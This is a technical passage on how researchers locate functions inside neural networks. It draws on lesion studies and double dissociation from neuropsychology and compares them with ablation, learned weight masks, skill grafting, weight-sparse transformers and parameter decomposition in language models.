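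Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, proposed replacing a unit's output with the constant that does the least damage, so that harm caused by an unsuitable replacement is not mistaken for evidence that the unit matters. A constant of 1 would make both units in the example look unnecessary on these test inputs. Some researchers instead search for the ablations that do the most damage, as a stricter test of whether a part is unused.

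The choice of ablation method also matters for claims about parameters. Setting a unit to zero has the same effect as setting all its outgoing weights to zero. Mean ablation does the same and adds a constant to the input of each later unit. Resampling doesn't correspond to any fixed change in the weights, because the replacement value varies between trials. Zero ablation is therefore the most literal way to delete parameters, but it often puts the network in a state it would never otherwise enter.

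Connectionists had faced a similar choice about how to damage a network. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) write in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* that modellers have removed units or connections, scaled down the weights, and added noise to weights or activations, often assuming that these methods have equivalent effects on behaviour. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria reports that he and Nick Chater found similar patterns whether they removed units, removed connections, scaled the weights or added noise to them. The items that a network had learned first were generally the last it lost. But in later simulations, the type of damage affected how quickly performance on regular items fell relative to performance on irregular ones.

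### How much harm any damage does

Karl Lashley's experiments on rats in the 1920s show why the size of an injury matters. Davies recounts in *Double Dissociation* that rats lost the ability to tell bright from dark only after injury to one area of the cortex. But an injury anywhere in the cortex impaired their ability to run a complex maze, provided that it covered more than 15 percent of the cortex. An experimenter who destroyed 20 percent of the cortex in one place would see a large impairment in maze-running, but would have no reason to locate that ability there.

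If removing 500 chosen weights from a network lowers performance, the drop matters only if it is greater than the drop from removing 500 random weights. The random weights should come from the same layers as the chosen ones, because some layers may be more fragile than others. One random set is too few, because the drop varies from set to set.

*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes how this variation can mislead. Its network used a single mechanism, yet some damaged copies seemed to show opposite selective impairments. These copies came from the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose random damage harms two tasks equally on average, and the difference between a damaged network's scores on them follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points. Out of 200 damaged copies, about five will score more than 10 points higher on the first task, and about five will score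 more than 10 points higher on the second. Someone who published one case from each tail would seem to have found two separate functions.

Small networks are especially prone to such accidents. Bullinaria measures the risk with the ratio

C = cᵢⱼ / Σₖ cᵢₖ,

where cᵢⱼ is the contribution of hidden unit j to output unit i (its activation times the connecting weight) and the sum is the total contribution from all units. If C is greater than 1, the other contributions add up to a number of the opposite sign, so removing this single connection reverses the sign of the total. In one of his tasks, many contributions had ratios above 1 when the network had 30 hidden units, and very few did when it had 100. He concludes that a modeller may need tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task strictly requires. Otherwise individual units may behave like modules just because there are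 so few of them.

An effect of damage that is too large to be chance may still be specific to one trained network. In their 1993 work on deep dyslexia, Plaut and Shallice removed 70 percent of one set of connections in a network that had learned the meanings of 40 words. The damaged network got 78 percent of animals right but only 3 percent of body parts. After the same damage, a network with a different layout got 96 percent of animals and 56 percent of body parts right, and had trouble with foods and outdoor objects instead. An earlier network by Hinton and Shallice had stayed unusually accurate on foods after damage, but a second one that differed only in its random starting weights had not. A researcher who had damaged only one of these networks might have concluded that it had a location for animals or foods.

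### From opposite impairments to separate parts

Damage that impairs one ability but spares another does not show that the two depend on different parts, because one ability may simply demand more of the same part. For example, a damaged knee may stop someone running but leave her able to walk, because running demands more of the knee. Neuropsychologists rule out this explanation by finding the opposite case, in which another injury stops someone walking but leaves her able to run.

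A pair of opposite impairments like this is a double dissociation. Bullinaria describes a famous example from reading. One patient, KT, could read every regular word and made-up word but only 47 percent of irregular words. Another, WB, could read 90 percent of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. The two cases seem to support the dual-route account, with KT's injury affecting the mental lexicon and WB's affecting the pronunciation rules.

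One can set out the inference as follows:

1. One injury impairs task I much more than task II.
2. Another injury impairs task II much more than task I.
3. If both tasks used the same parts and one was simply harder, the harder task would suffer more both times.
4. After each injury, the undamaged parts go on working as before.
5. Therefore each task probably depends on a part that the other does not need.

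The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955, also required the two injuries to be in different places. He called double dissociation "what is needed for conclusive proof" of a specific function. Davies argues that reasoning from a double dissociation is an inference to the best explanation, and that neuropsychologists never really treated it as a rule of logic. On this view, a network that shows a double dissociation without separate parts adds a rival explanation that researchers must compare with the others, but it does not refute the method.

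Davies lists a further assumption, that all healthy people share the same mental architecture. Without it, KT and WB might have had different reading systems before their injuries. An experimenter can avoid this assumption by damaging two copies of the same trained network.

The third premise is too strong as stated. Suppose both tasks depend on one resource, but losing it affects them at different rates. A patient with light damage might score 90 on task I and 70 on task II, while a patient with heavy damage scores 20 and 40. The first patient does better on task I than on task II, and the second does the reverse, although there is only one resource. But the first patient still outscores the second on both tasks. If each patient outscores the other on one task, different amounts of damage to a single resource cannot explain the result, provided that more damage always lowers both scores.

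The tasks may also differ in ways other than the one the experimenter is studying. Virginia Marchman trained a network on English past tenses and found that damage harmed regular verbs more than irregular ones. Bullinaria points out that she had presented the irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as the regular ones. In his own networks, regular items withstood damage better than irregular ones at equal frequency, but the reverse was true when the irregular items were common enough. He reports that damage throughout a single distributed network can even produce a strong double dissociation between common irregular items and rare regular ones.

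### Concrete and abstract words

David Plaut's *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995) tests the inference on a network whose construction is fully known. The paper addresses a puzzle raised by two patients, PW, who read 67 percent of concrete words but only 13 percent of abstract ones, and CAV, who read 36 percent of concrete words and 55 percent of abstract ones. One could naturally conclude that the brain has separate parts for the two kinds of word.

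The network came from Plaut and Shallice's 1993 work. It learned 20 concrete and 20 abstract words, in pairs that differed by one letter, such as ROPE and ROLE. Letter units fed ten intermediate units, which fed 98 units for features of meaning. The meaning units also formed a loop with ten "clean-up" units, which pulled a roughly correct meaning towards the exact one. A further network turned the meaning into sounds. Concrete and abstract words used the same route, and no unit was reserved for either kind.

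The meanings of concrete words had an average of 18.2 features, and those of abstract words had 4.7. Plaut and Shallice gave concrete words more features because of evidence that people find it easier to say things about what those words refer to. They trained the network until it read all 40 words correctly, then removed random connections at five locations and nine levels of severity, making 50 separate lesions for each combination. The table gives some of the average results.

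| Connections damaged | Share removed | Concrete words correct | Abstract words correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to intermediate units | 20% | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| Meaning to clean-up units | 20% | 78.9% | 78.8% |
| Meaning to clean-up units | 70% | 28.4% | 42.7% |
| Clean-up units to meaning | 70% | 12.2% | 21.6% |
| Meaning back to intermediate units | 70% | 67.7% | 67.0% |

The first and third rows form a strong double dissociation. The network with damage near the letters does better on concrete words than the network with severe clean-up damage, but worse on abstract words. Different amounts of damage to a single resource could not produce this pattern.

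This happens because a concrete word has many features, so it turns on many meaning units, which drive the clean-up units firmly on or off. An abstract word turns on few, so the clean-up units stay near the middle of their range and help less. The network can therefore still read concrete words after damage to the direct route from letters to meaning, because the clean-up loop repairs the result. If severe damage disables the loop, concrete words lose more help than abstract ones. Plaut and Shallice found support for this in the undamaged network, where the clean-up units' activations were much closer to 0 or 1 for concrete words.

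The connections to the clean-up units were not specific to concrete words, because severely lesioning them also made the network misread 57 percent of the abstract words. They helped complete the pattern of meaning for any word, which mattered more for some words than for others. It would therefore have been wrong to infer separate modules for concrete and abstract words from these results, as *Commentary on Thomas* notes standard neuropsychological reasoning would have done.

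Bullinaria thinks the result is compatible with his view that double dissociations don't arise in fully distributed networks once one controls for small size and unequal frequency. The direct route and the clean-up loop contribute to different degrees to the two kinds of word, and he sees only a disagreement about whether to call them modules. This is a fair reading of the averages. An experimenter could rightly conclude from them that the two places do different things, but she would still have to find out what each does. She could not have learned much from the kinds of mistake either, since Plaut and Shallice got mixtures of visual and semantic errors from damage at many points along the route.

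Individual lesions are a less reliable guide than averages. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, report that in Plaut's study random damage to either pathway could produce either impairment. They tested a simpler network that had letter units, meaning units and connections among the meaning units, but no intermediate or clean-up units. They trained ten versions on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words and made ten damaged copies of each version, giving 100 simulated patients. After damage to the connections from letters to meaning, most patients did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words.

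Malharin and colleagues count this as a double dissociation because one patient of each type is traditionally enough. By that low standard, ordinary variation among random lesions counts as evidence for modules. Their other result is more informative. Damage to the connections among the meaning units harmed concrete words more in all but a few borderline cases, where the damage was slight. This pattern is evidence about those connections because it holds across almost 100 patients, while a contrast between two patients may only reflect which connections each happened to lose.

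Chater concludes that double dissociation, as an abstract principle, cannot reliably reveal cognitive structure, and that psychologists have to judge each piece of evidence from brain damage on its merits. The reading network supports his conclusion, because Plaut and Shallice could make sense of the dissociation only once they knew how the network coded meanings and what its clean-up loop did.

### Damage that spreads

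Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, argued against the fourth premise, that undamaged parts go on working as before. She called this the locality assumption and said it is probably false in general. She compared the conclusions one would draw with and without it for three impairments (losing knowledge of living things, having trouble disengaging visual attention, and failing to recognise faces overtly), and in each case found those drawn without it more plausible.

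If damage has only local effects, a patient who has lost knowledge of living things seems to have had a special store for it. A model that Farah had developed with McClelland instead had separate stores for visual and functional features, and its knowledge of living things depended more heavily on the visual ones. Damage to the visual store therefore impaired knowledge of living things most. It also made the model worse at retrieving their functional features, although the functional store was intact, because the two stores supported each other.

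A two-unit example shows the effect. Unit V receives an input of 1 from a word and switches on. Unit F receives 0.7 from the word and 0.5 from V, and needs a total of 1 to switch on. Normally both units come on. If we remove V, F receives only 0.7 and stays off, although it is undamaged. An experimenter who assumed that removing V disrupted only V's own function would conclude that V had performed F's function.

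The phrase "working as before" has two meanings here. One is that F still turns any given total into the same activation, which is true because its weights and threshold have not changed. In this sense, locality holds for every network that receives no further training after the damage. The other is that F's activation stays the same, which is false because F now receives a different total. The fourth premise needs activations to stay the same, and in a network whose parts depend on one another, they do not.

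Other researchers disputed how much followed from Farah's criticism. The commentary *Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994) agreed that psychologists should give up locality, but denied that they must therefore accept distributed representations. It noted that much recent work already relied on neither. Plaut (1994), in *Parallel Distributed-Processing Challenges the Strong Modularity Hypothesis, Not the Locality Assumption*, thought that Farah had rejected the wrong assumption. Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997), in *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?*, asked in what sense her computational models violated the locality assumption at all. The example of V and F suggests that the answer depends on which kind of constancy is meant.

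### Deleting transistors

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers had designed and fully understood. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor from the 1970s, running the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They deleted each of its 3,510 transistors, one at a time, and checked whether each game would still start.

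Deleting any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and deleting any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 were each necessary for only one or two of the games. Deleting some of these stopped only Donkey Kong, so they counted as Donkey Kong transistors by the tests of necessity and specificity.

These transistors were not specialized for a single game. Each helps to carry out an elementary operation, such as adding two digits, which one game may use in circumstances that the others never create. Suppose Donkey Kong depends on an operation that one program in ten uses. If programs use it independently of one another, the chance that neither of the other two games uses it is 0.9², or 81 percent, so the transistor will probably look specific to Donkey Kong. With 19 other games, the chance that none used it would fall to about 14 percent.

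The deletions still gave correct predictions about which games would fail to start. But it would be a mistake to describe a transistor's role in terms of a game, because a correct description, such as "this transistor carries a digit", would also cover programs that nobody had tried. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, make a similar complaint about research on language models. They argue that many studies find a component that affects some behaviour and treat this as an explanation, without specifying what operation the component performs. They add that neuroscientists had long known where the brain's speech circuits were, but understood what each part did only after theorists had proposed the steps involved.

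One could reasonably object that a single transistor is too small to have an interesting function, whereas a brain region or an attention head is not, but we would still have no way of telling beforehand which size is right. The researchers could also check their results against the processor's design, an advantage that most studies of networks lack.

### Language models that compensate

A processor usually fails when it loses an essential transistor, but a language model may keep working after it loses a part it normally uses. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers while a model was recalling facts, and found that a later attention layer often then contributed more to the right answer. They also found late feed-forward layers that normally lower the score of the likeliest next word. When an ablation had already lowered that score, these layers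 lowered it less.

This happened in a model trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and so might be expected to encourage backups. The remaining weights all stayed the same, so the model did not relearn anything in the way Bullinaria warns brain-damaged patients may before anyone tests them. The later layers computed a different output because their input had changed.

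Suppose an attention head adds 3 points to the score of the correct word. When an experimenter removes it, a later head adds 2 more points than before, so the score falls by only 1. The first head's direct effect is 3 and its total effect is 1, so the total effect understates what the head normally contributes. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter has to hold the later head at its original activation, much as Millière and Buckner's definition of a direct cause requires. Stich raised the same kind of objection to Clark's test when he argued that another belief might have taken the first one's place.

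Both numbers are correct. The total effect measures how deleting the head changes the model's output, and the direct effect measures what the head was adding to that output before the deletion. A claim about where the model normally recalls a fact needs the direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several families of models processing ordinary text and found that this compensation was widespread but imperfect. Its strength varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes later parts of the model more than made up for the loss. This variation makes it hard to correct an ablation score with one standard adjustment.

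Rushing and Nanda traced some of the repair to a step in which a transformer rescales its final vector to a standard size before producing its output. In a simplified case, suppose the vector has a value of 6 in the direction of the correct word, 3 of which comes from one head, and 8 in an unrelated direction. Its length is √(6² + 8²) = 10, so rescaling it to length 1 gives the correct word 0.6. Without the head, the vector is (3, 8) and its length is about 8.5, so the correct word gets about 0.35. If the model had still divided by 10, the correct word would have got 0.3. Rescaling has restored about a sixth of the loss, although no other part has acted as a backup by changing what it contributes.

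### Units that respond to sentences

Some researchers choose which units to ablate using a method borrowed from brain imaging. Neuroscientists find a person's language regions by comparing brain activity while the person reads sentences with activity while they read lists of made-up words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, made the same comparison in 18 language models. When they ablated the units that responded most strongly to sentences relative to made-up words, the models got much worse at language tasks. Ablating the same number of random units did not have this effect.

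The random control shows that the effect did not come merely from the number of units removed, but it does not show that the selected units are specific to language. These units responded strongly to ordinary sentences, so they may matter for anything a model does with text, including arithmetic problems written in words. A test of specificity would need to show that some other ability survives their removal, which is hard because nearly every task for a language model involves reading a prompt.

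A better control is a set of units selected in the same way for a different ability. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used this control in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks in Language Models*. They selected units for mathematics and for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, in 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. Ablating the mathematics units often harmed performance on theory of mind more than ablating the theory-of-mind units did. Ablating units that had responded weakly sometimes did more harm than ablating units that had responded strongly.

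So choosing units by contrast can produce both false positives and false negatives in the same model. The false negatives occur partly because a unit's influence on the next unit is its activation multiplied by its outgoing weight. A unit with an activation of 5 and an outgoing weight of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the next unit's input. A unit with an activation of 0.2 and a weight of 10 adds 2, but a search for the most active units would miss it.

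## Finding subsets of weights by masking and transplanting

Strong activation is a poor guide to which units matter, so some researchers choose parts by their effect on performance. They delete as much of a network as they can without stopping it from doing a task. The remaining parts are sufficient for the task, and if there are few of them, they may be where the network does it.

### Trimming units and connections

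In *Skeletonization* (1988), Mozer and Smolensky complained that opening up a network reveals only "a big pile of goo". They wanted to know what each unit was for, and defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with the unit. Measuring this directly takes a full pass through the training examples for every unit, so they estimated it from a derivative, which gives the change in error when the unit's output is turned down slightly.

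A unit's relevance can differ greatly from the size of its weights. In one test, input A predicted the correct output perfectly, and input B had a correlation of 0.6 with that output. Averaged over 100 trained networks, the weight from A was 3.15 and the weight from B was 1.23, but B's relevance was close to zero because the network didn't need B.

Mozer and Smolensky also trained a network to tell eastbound from westbound toy trains by seven features. Either of two pairs of features was enough for the task, but the trained network used nearly all seven. They removed the least relevant input, retrained the network, and repeated this until two inputs were left. All 100 runs ended with one of the two adequate pairs. There are 21 possible pairs, so removing inputs at random would have left an adequate pair 9.5 percent of the time.

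This produced a network that followed a simple rule, but the original network had been using a different one. Ending with one adequate pair also did not show that the other pair was useless. Later methods have the same two problems.

LeCun, Denker and Solla (1989), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, removed single weights to make networks generalise better and run faster, rather than to understand them. They defined a weight's saliency as the change in the training objective caused by deleting it, which they estimated from second derivatives. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, replied that this method often removes the wrong weights, as does deleting the smallest ones. Their own method uses all the second derivatives, including those for pairs of weights, so unlike elastic weight consolidation, it can account for combinations of weights whose effects cancel.

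### How a mask is learned

A learned weight mask allows for such combinations by judging all the weights together. In the version by Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, the experimenter first trains a network in the ordinary way and freezes its weights. She then picks a sub-task, such as the addition problems for a network that can both add and multiply. Each weight i gets a new adjustable number lᵢ, which sets the probability of keeping that weight:

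pᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−lᵢ)).

At the start, lᵢ is about 2.2, so every weight has a 90 percent chance of staying. In each round of training, the program draws a mask of zeros and ones from these probabilities, multiplies the weights by it, and measures the error on the sub-task. Gradient descent then adjusts only the numbers lᵢ, to reduce

error on the sub-task + α Σᵢ lᵢ.

The second term pushes every lᵢ down. When the sub-task needs a weight, dropping it raises the error, so the first term pushes back. Otherwise nothing opposes the penalty, and the probability falls. At the end, the experimenter keeps the weights whose probability is above one half. The mask has to be all-or-nothing because intermediate values could rescale the weights and so change what the network computes. (Gradients cannot pass through an all-or-nothing choice, so the program substitutes the slope of a smooth approximation.)

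If α is too small, the mask keeps useless weights, and sub-tasks seem to share more weights than they do. If α is too large, the mask discards weights the sub-task needs. Csordás and colleagues chose α by training a mask on the whole task, raising α until performance began to drop, and then lowering it a little. The technique is still used on transformers. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes a variant that penalises nonzero mask entries directly.

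Testing the network on the sub-task with only the kept weights shows whether they are sufficient for it. Inverting the mask, so that the network has only the weights that the mask dropped, shows whether the kept weights are necessary for the sub-task and, if the experimenter also tests other sub-tasks, whether they are specific to it.

A mask can only select whole weights. In the four-weight matrix W, a mask trained on either of the two associations would have to keep all four weights, since removing any of them damages both associations. The two masks would overlap completely even though each association has its own component. Overlapping masks therefore show that two functions share weights, but the functions could still be separable in another way, such as into components.

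### Different functions and repeated functions

Csordás and colleagues tested whether networks specialise and whether they reuse their parts. A network specialises if it uses different weights for different functions, which would help protect each function from catastrophic interference. It reuses its parts if it performs the same function with the same weights wherever that function comes up, so it would not have to learn the function twice.

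To test specialisation, they trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. Both operations used the same input and output units, and an extra input indicated which one to perform. They used a feedforward network, in which activity passes through the layers once, and an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from one time step to the next. Both networks were almost perfect before masking.

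| Weights kept | Feedforward: addition | Feedforward: multiplication | LSTM: addition | LSTM: multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition mask | 100% | 0% | 100% | 3% |
| All except addition mask | 13% | 69% | 2% | 6% |
| Multiplication mask | 1% | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| All except multiplication mask | 20% | 17% | 1% | 2% |

With only the weights selected by one mask, a network could perform that mask's operation but not the other. Given a multiplication problem, the feedforward network with only its addition weights tended to add the numbers instead. But inverting the masks showed that the two operations shared many weights, especially in the LSTM, where removing the weights for one operation ruined both. They shared more in the input and output layers than in the hidden ones. The networks had specialised, but not enough for either operation to be removed without damaging the other.

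Csordás and colleagues tested whether networks reuse weights by training them to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate input and output units for each. The same hidden weights could have computed both sums, but the networks apparently learned addition separately for each. The masks for the two sums shared few weights. When the researchers removed the weights for the first sum, the feedforward network's accuracy fell to 20 percent on that sum but stayed at 94 percent on the second. The LSTM's accuracy was 2 percent on the first sum and 100 percent on the second.

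The separate inputs alone could produce this result, because removing the connections from a and b must ruin their sum. Csordás and colleagues therefore inverted the mask only in the hidden layers and gave the input and output layers the weights needed for either sum. The LSTM then scored 16 percent on the first sum and 97 percent on the second, so the hidden layers accounted for much of the separation. The feedforward network separated the sums less cleanly, scoring 7 percent on the first and 62 percent on the second.

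They also checked that their method could detect reuse where it existed. They copied one sum's input and output weights to the other, so the hidden layers received the same signals for both. The two sums' masks then shared almost all their hidden weights.

A third experiment used handwritten digits with the pixels scrambled differently for each task. A new first layer could undo each scrambling, so the rest of the network could stay the same. Yet the tasks shared less than 20 percent of the weights until the network began to run out of free ones. The experiment trained weights and masks together, so it measures what training tends to produce, not where functions are located in a finished network. When the masks started with a strong preference for old weights, the later layers shared much more, which shows that a solution with reuse existed but ordinary training did not reach it. Csordás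 and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because the same weights must both direct information to the right place and transform it.

They also trained image classifiers on ten classes and then learned masks using nine of the classes at a time. Accuracy on the omitted class fell by 40 to 60 percent in a simple network, and by almost 100 percent for some classes in a 110-layer network, while accuracy on the other classes fell little. The masks kept the omitted class's output connections, so the drop came from removing weights in earlier layers. Without those weights, the network mistook aeroplanes for birds and ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds.

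The last experiments concerned rules. The SCAN dataset contains commands that a network must translate into moves, such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP". Csordás and colleagues trained an LSTM and a transformer on every kind of command, then learned masks from restricted sets of commands. One set included "jump" only on its own. The masked networks did much worse on the missing combinations of "jump" with other words, although the full networks had learned them. In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the weights leading to the output for JUMP. A transformer trained on school mathematics likewise did worse on hard problems when its mask was learned from easy ones.

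Csordás and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned patterns for particular combinations instead of reusable rules. This follows only if a mask shows how the network already does the task, but the penalty favors the smallest set of weights that can handle the restricted commands. If some shortcut can handle "jump" alone, the mask may remove the connections between "jump" and a general rule, even if the intact network normally uses them.

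### Whether a mask finds a function or builds one

Choosing which weights to delete is a way of training a network. Suppose four connections with random weights of 0.9, −0.6, 0.4 and −0.2 all carry an input x to the same output. Together they produce 0.5x. If we keep only the −0.6 and the −0.2, the output becomes −0.8x, which reverses the sign of every input, even though the full network preserves signs and no one trained it to reverse them. Twenty such weights would have over a million subsets, many with quite different outputs.

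Real networks have far more possible masks. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) reports that an untrained network with a random mask gets 10 percent of handwritten digits right, the rate expected by chance, while a well-chosen mask does far better without changing the weights it keeps. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) notes that learned masks had reached 65.4 percent accuracy on a set of photographs in ten classes, and describes an improved method that matched a dense network's performance. Good performance after masking therefore doesn't show that the original network could already do the task.

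One control is to learn a mask in the same way on an untrained network. *Break It Down* (2023) includes this control because an equally good result from random weights would mean that the subnetworks' behaviour did not depend on what the original model had learned. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021), masks for linguistic tasks were more accurate than a conventional probe on pretrained models and less accurate on random models. The masks were thus better than the probe at extracting what the models had learned, and less able to learn the tasks by themselves.

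This control can still miss a function that masking has built from trained parts. A network trained to recognise animals may contain detectors for fur and feathers, which a mask could combine to perform a task the network has never done. An untrained network would lack those detectors, so masking might fail there even though the trained network could not perform the task before masking either.

Csordás and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing sub-tasks from the network's own training data, because the easiest way to do well on these is usually to keep weights that already perform them. They also masked only the early or only the late layers. If masking had produced a different procedure, the masked layers should no longer have worked with the unmasked ones, but performance usually fell only a little. The main exception came when they masked the early layers of their largest feedforward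 network on the double-addition task. They suspect that this network normally combined several pathways, which the mask cut in half.

Another test on that task supports the idea of several pathways. When the experimenters removed the hidden weights the mask had found for one sum, but left the input and output layers completely unmasked, the network was still around 90 percent accurate on both sums. Those weights were sufficient for the sum, but other hidden weights could compute it too, so the sum doesn't belong to the masked weights alone.

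If several sets of weights are sufficient, masks learned from different random starts may select different ones. For pairs of classes in a small image network, Csordás and colleagues found that two masks shared an average of 93 percent of the weights kept by at least one of them. *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (2023) found far less agreement in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. Its masks selected weights critical to chosen sets of facts, and only about 3.7 percent of the weights selected in any of three runs appeared in all three. Three masks are less likely to agree than two, and the objectives differed, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, the second figure is too low to treat any one such mask as the location of the facts.

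### Moving a skill into the original model

A mask that sets unwanted weights to zero has the drawbacks of zero ablation. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a particular task, makes another replacement available. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, start with the original weights θ_pre and move in a few of the fine-tuned weights θ_ft:

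θ_graft = θ_pre + γ ⊙ (θ_ft − θ_pre).

The mask γ has a 1 for each weight to move and a 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. If the original weights are (2, 1, 0.5), the fine-tuned weights are (2.1, −1, 0.6) and the mask is (0, 1, 0), the grafted weights are (2, −1, 0.5). Gradient descent finds the mask that gives the best performance on the task while moving very few weights.

Panigrahi and colleagues tried this with RoBERTa-base, a language model with around 100 million parameters, on 13 tasks such as judging whether a review is favourable. Moving fewer than 8,500 weights, or about 0.01 percent, recovered most of the performance gained by fine-tuning. With 4,096 training examples, average accuracy fell only from 92 to 91.3 percent on single-sentence tasks and from 84.3 to 80.9 percent on sentence-pair tasks. At such small sizes, the learned sets did much better than random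 sets or sets of the weights that had changed most during fine-tuning.

They summarise this as recovering over 95 percent of the fine-tuned model's accuracy, but guessing would achieve some of that accuracy. On QNLI, a task with two possible answers, the fine-tuned model scored 88.0 percent and the graft 84.7 percent. The graft therefore recovered about 91 percent of the improvement over the 50 percent expected by chance, which is still impressive for so few weights.

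Panigrahi and colleagues also tried setting the weights outside the graft to zero instead of their original values, but this did not preserve the skill even when they kept 90 percent of the weights. The graft therefore locates what fine-tuning added to an existing model, not everything the task requires.

Training only the chosen weights, starting from the original model, gave 87.4 percent accuracy on QNLI, higher than the graft's. The search therefore found a place where training could put the skill, but it did not show that ordinary fine-tuning had put the skill only there. The graft's advantage over random sets of weights might also come from the selection process, because the random sets were not optimised for the task. A stricter control would learn a mask over random changes as large as those made by fine-tuning. Testing whether the chosen weights are necessary would also require resetting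 them in the fine-tuned model and checking whether the skill disappeared.

A failure to find a small set of weights that holds a skill may reflect the training method rather than the skill. Fine-tuning on a single task with AdamW, a widely used variant of gradient descent, left no small set that worked well, but adding a penalty on the total movement of the weights restored one.

When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned one model on eight tasks together, the sets for different tasks hardly overlapped, though those for similar tasks overlapped somewhat more. Moving the sets for several tasks at once kept around 70 percent of the gains on those tasks and related ones, and helped unrelated tasks less. The separation also reduced forgetting. Ordinary fine-tuning on two further tasks lowered accuracy on QNLI from 88.0 to 67.5 percent. Accuracy was 86.5 percent when each new task could change only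 the weights in its own set that were not already assigned to earlier tasks. To get this result, they reset the weights outside the relevant sets to their original values before testing each task.

### Training with most weights at zero

Masks might be easier to interpret if there were fewer weights to choose from. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). After each training step, they kept only the largest values in every weight matrix. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

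They then used learned masks to find the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. The masks removed nodes (single units or channels) by replacing each one's activation with its mean. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from the full model severely damaged the model's performance, so the circuits passed a test of necessity as well as sufficiency.

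The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 weights. One unit in the first feed-forward layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where that second signal selects the matching mark. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. One can state what each of these weights does without referring to thousands of others.

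Gao and colleagues' best evidence that the mask did not simply build a circuit by selecting weights comes from a different task, choosing how many brackets should close a list. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, and a later head uses a high average to detect a list within a list. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, so the circuit should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues found that the full, unmasked model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. If the mask had merely assembled a convenient procedure, there would be no reason to expect that procedure to predict a new error in the full model.

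Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. For a fixed total number of parameters, making a model sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to reach the capabilities of the leading systems. Even in the small models, some concepts remained spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

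Later work has moved from circuits to single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. This shows that the training method can make single weights much better candidates for the units to which functions are assigned. It does not show that they are the right units in dense models, where a function may belong to a component spread over many weights.

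To study an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These interventions change the dense model's activations, so they provide evidence about what it represents, but they do not identify which of its weights produce that representation.

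## Components that span many weights

No weight mask could separate the two associations in the four-weight matrix W, but components A and B did. We could find those components by hand because we knew which two inputs mattered. Parameter decomposition is a family of methods that use training to search for such components in networks whose mechanisms nobody knows in advance.

### What makes a good decomposition

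These methods treat all the parameters of a network as one long vector θ and write it as a sum of components:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

A component can extend over several attention heads or more than one layer. There are infinitely many ways to write a vector as a sum, and most of them are uninformative. Braun and colleagues therefore require that the components add up to the original parameters, that the network need as few of them as possible on any one input, and that each be as simple as possible. They derive these requirements from the principle that the shortest description of something is the best one.

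Rank is a rough measure of how simple a matrix is. A rank-one matrix is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. It measures how far an input lies along one direction and outputs a fixed vector scaled by that amount. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it. Here are three ways to divide W into parts that add up to it exactly.

| Components | Number needed for (1, 1) | Number needed for (1, −1) | Rank of each |
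|---|---|---|---|
| W as a single component | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The four separate weights | 4 | 4 | 1 |
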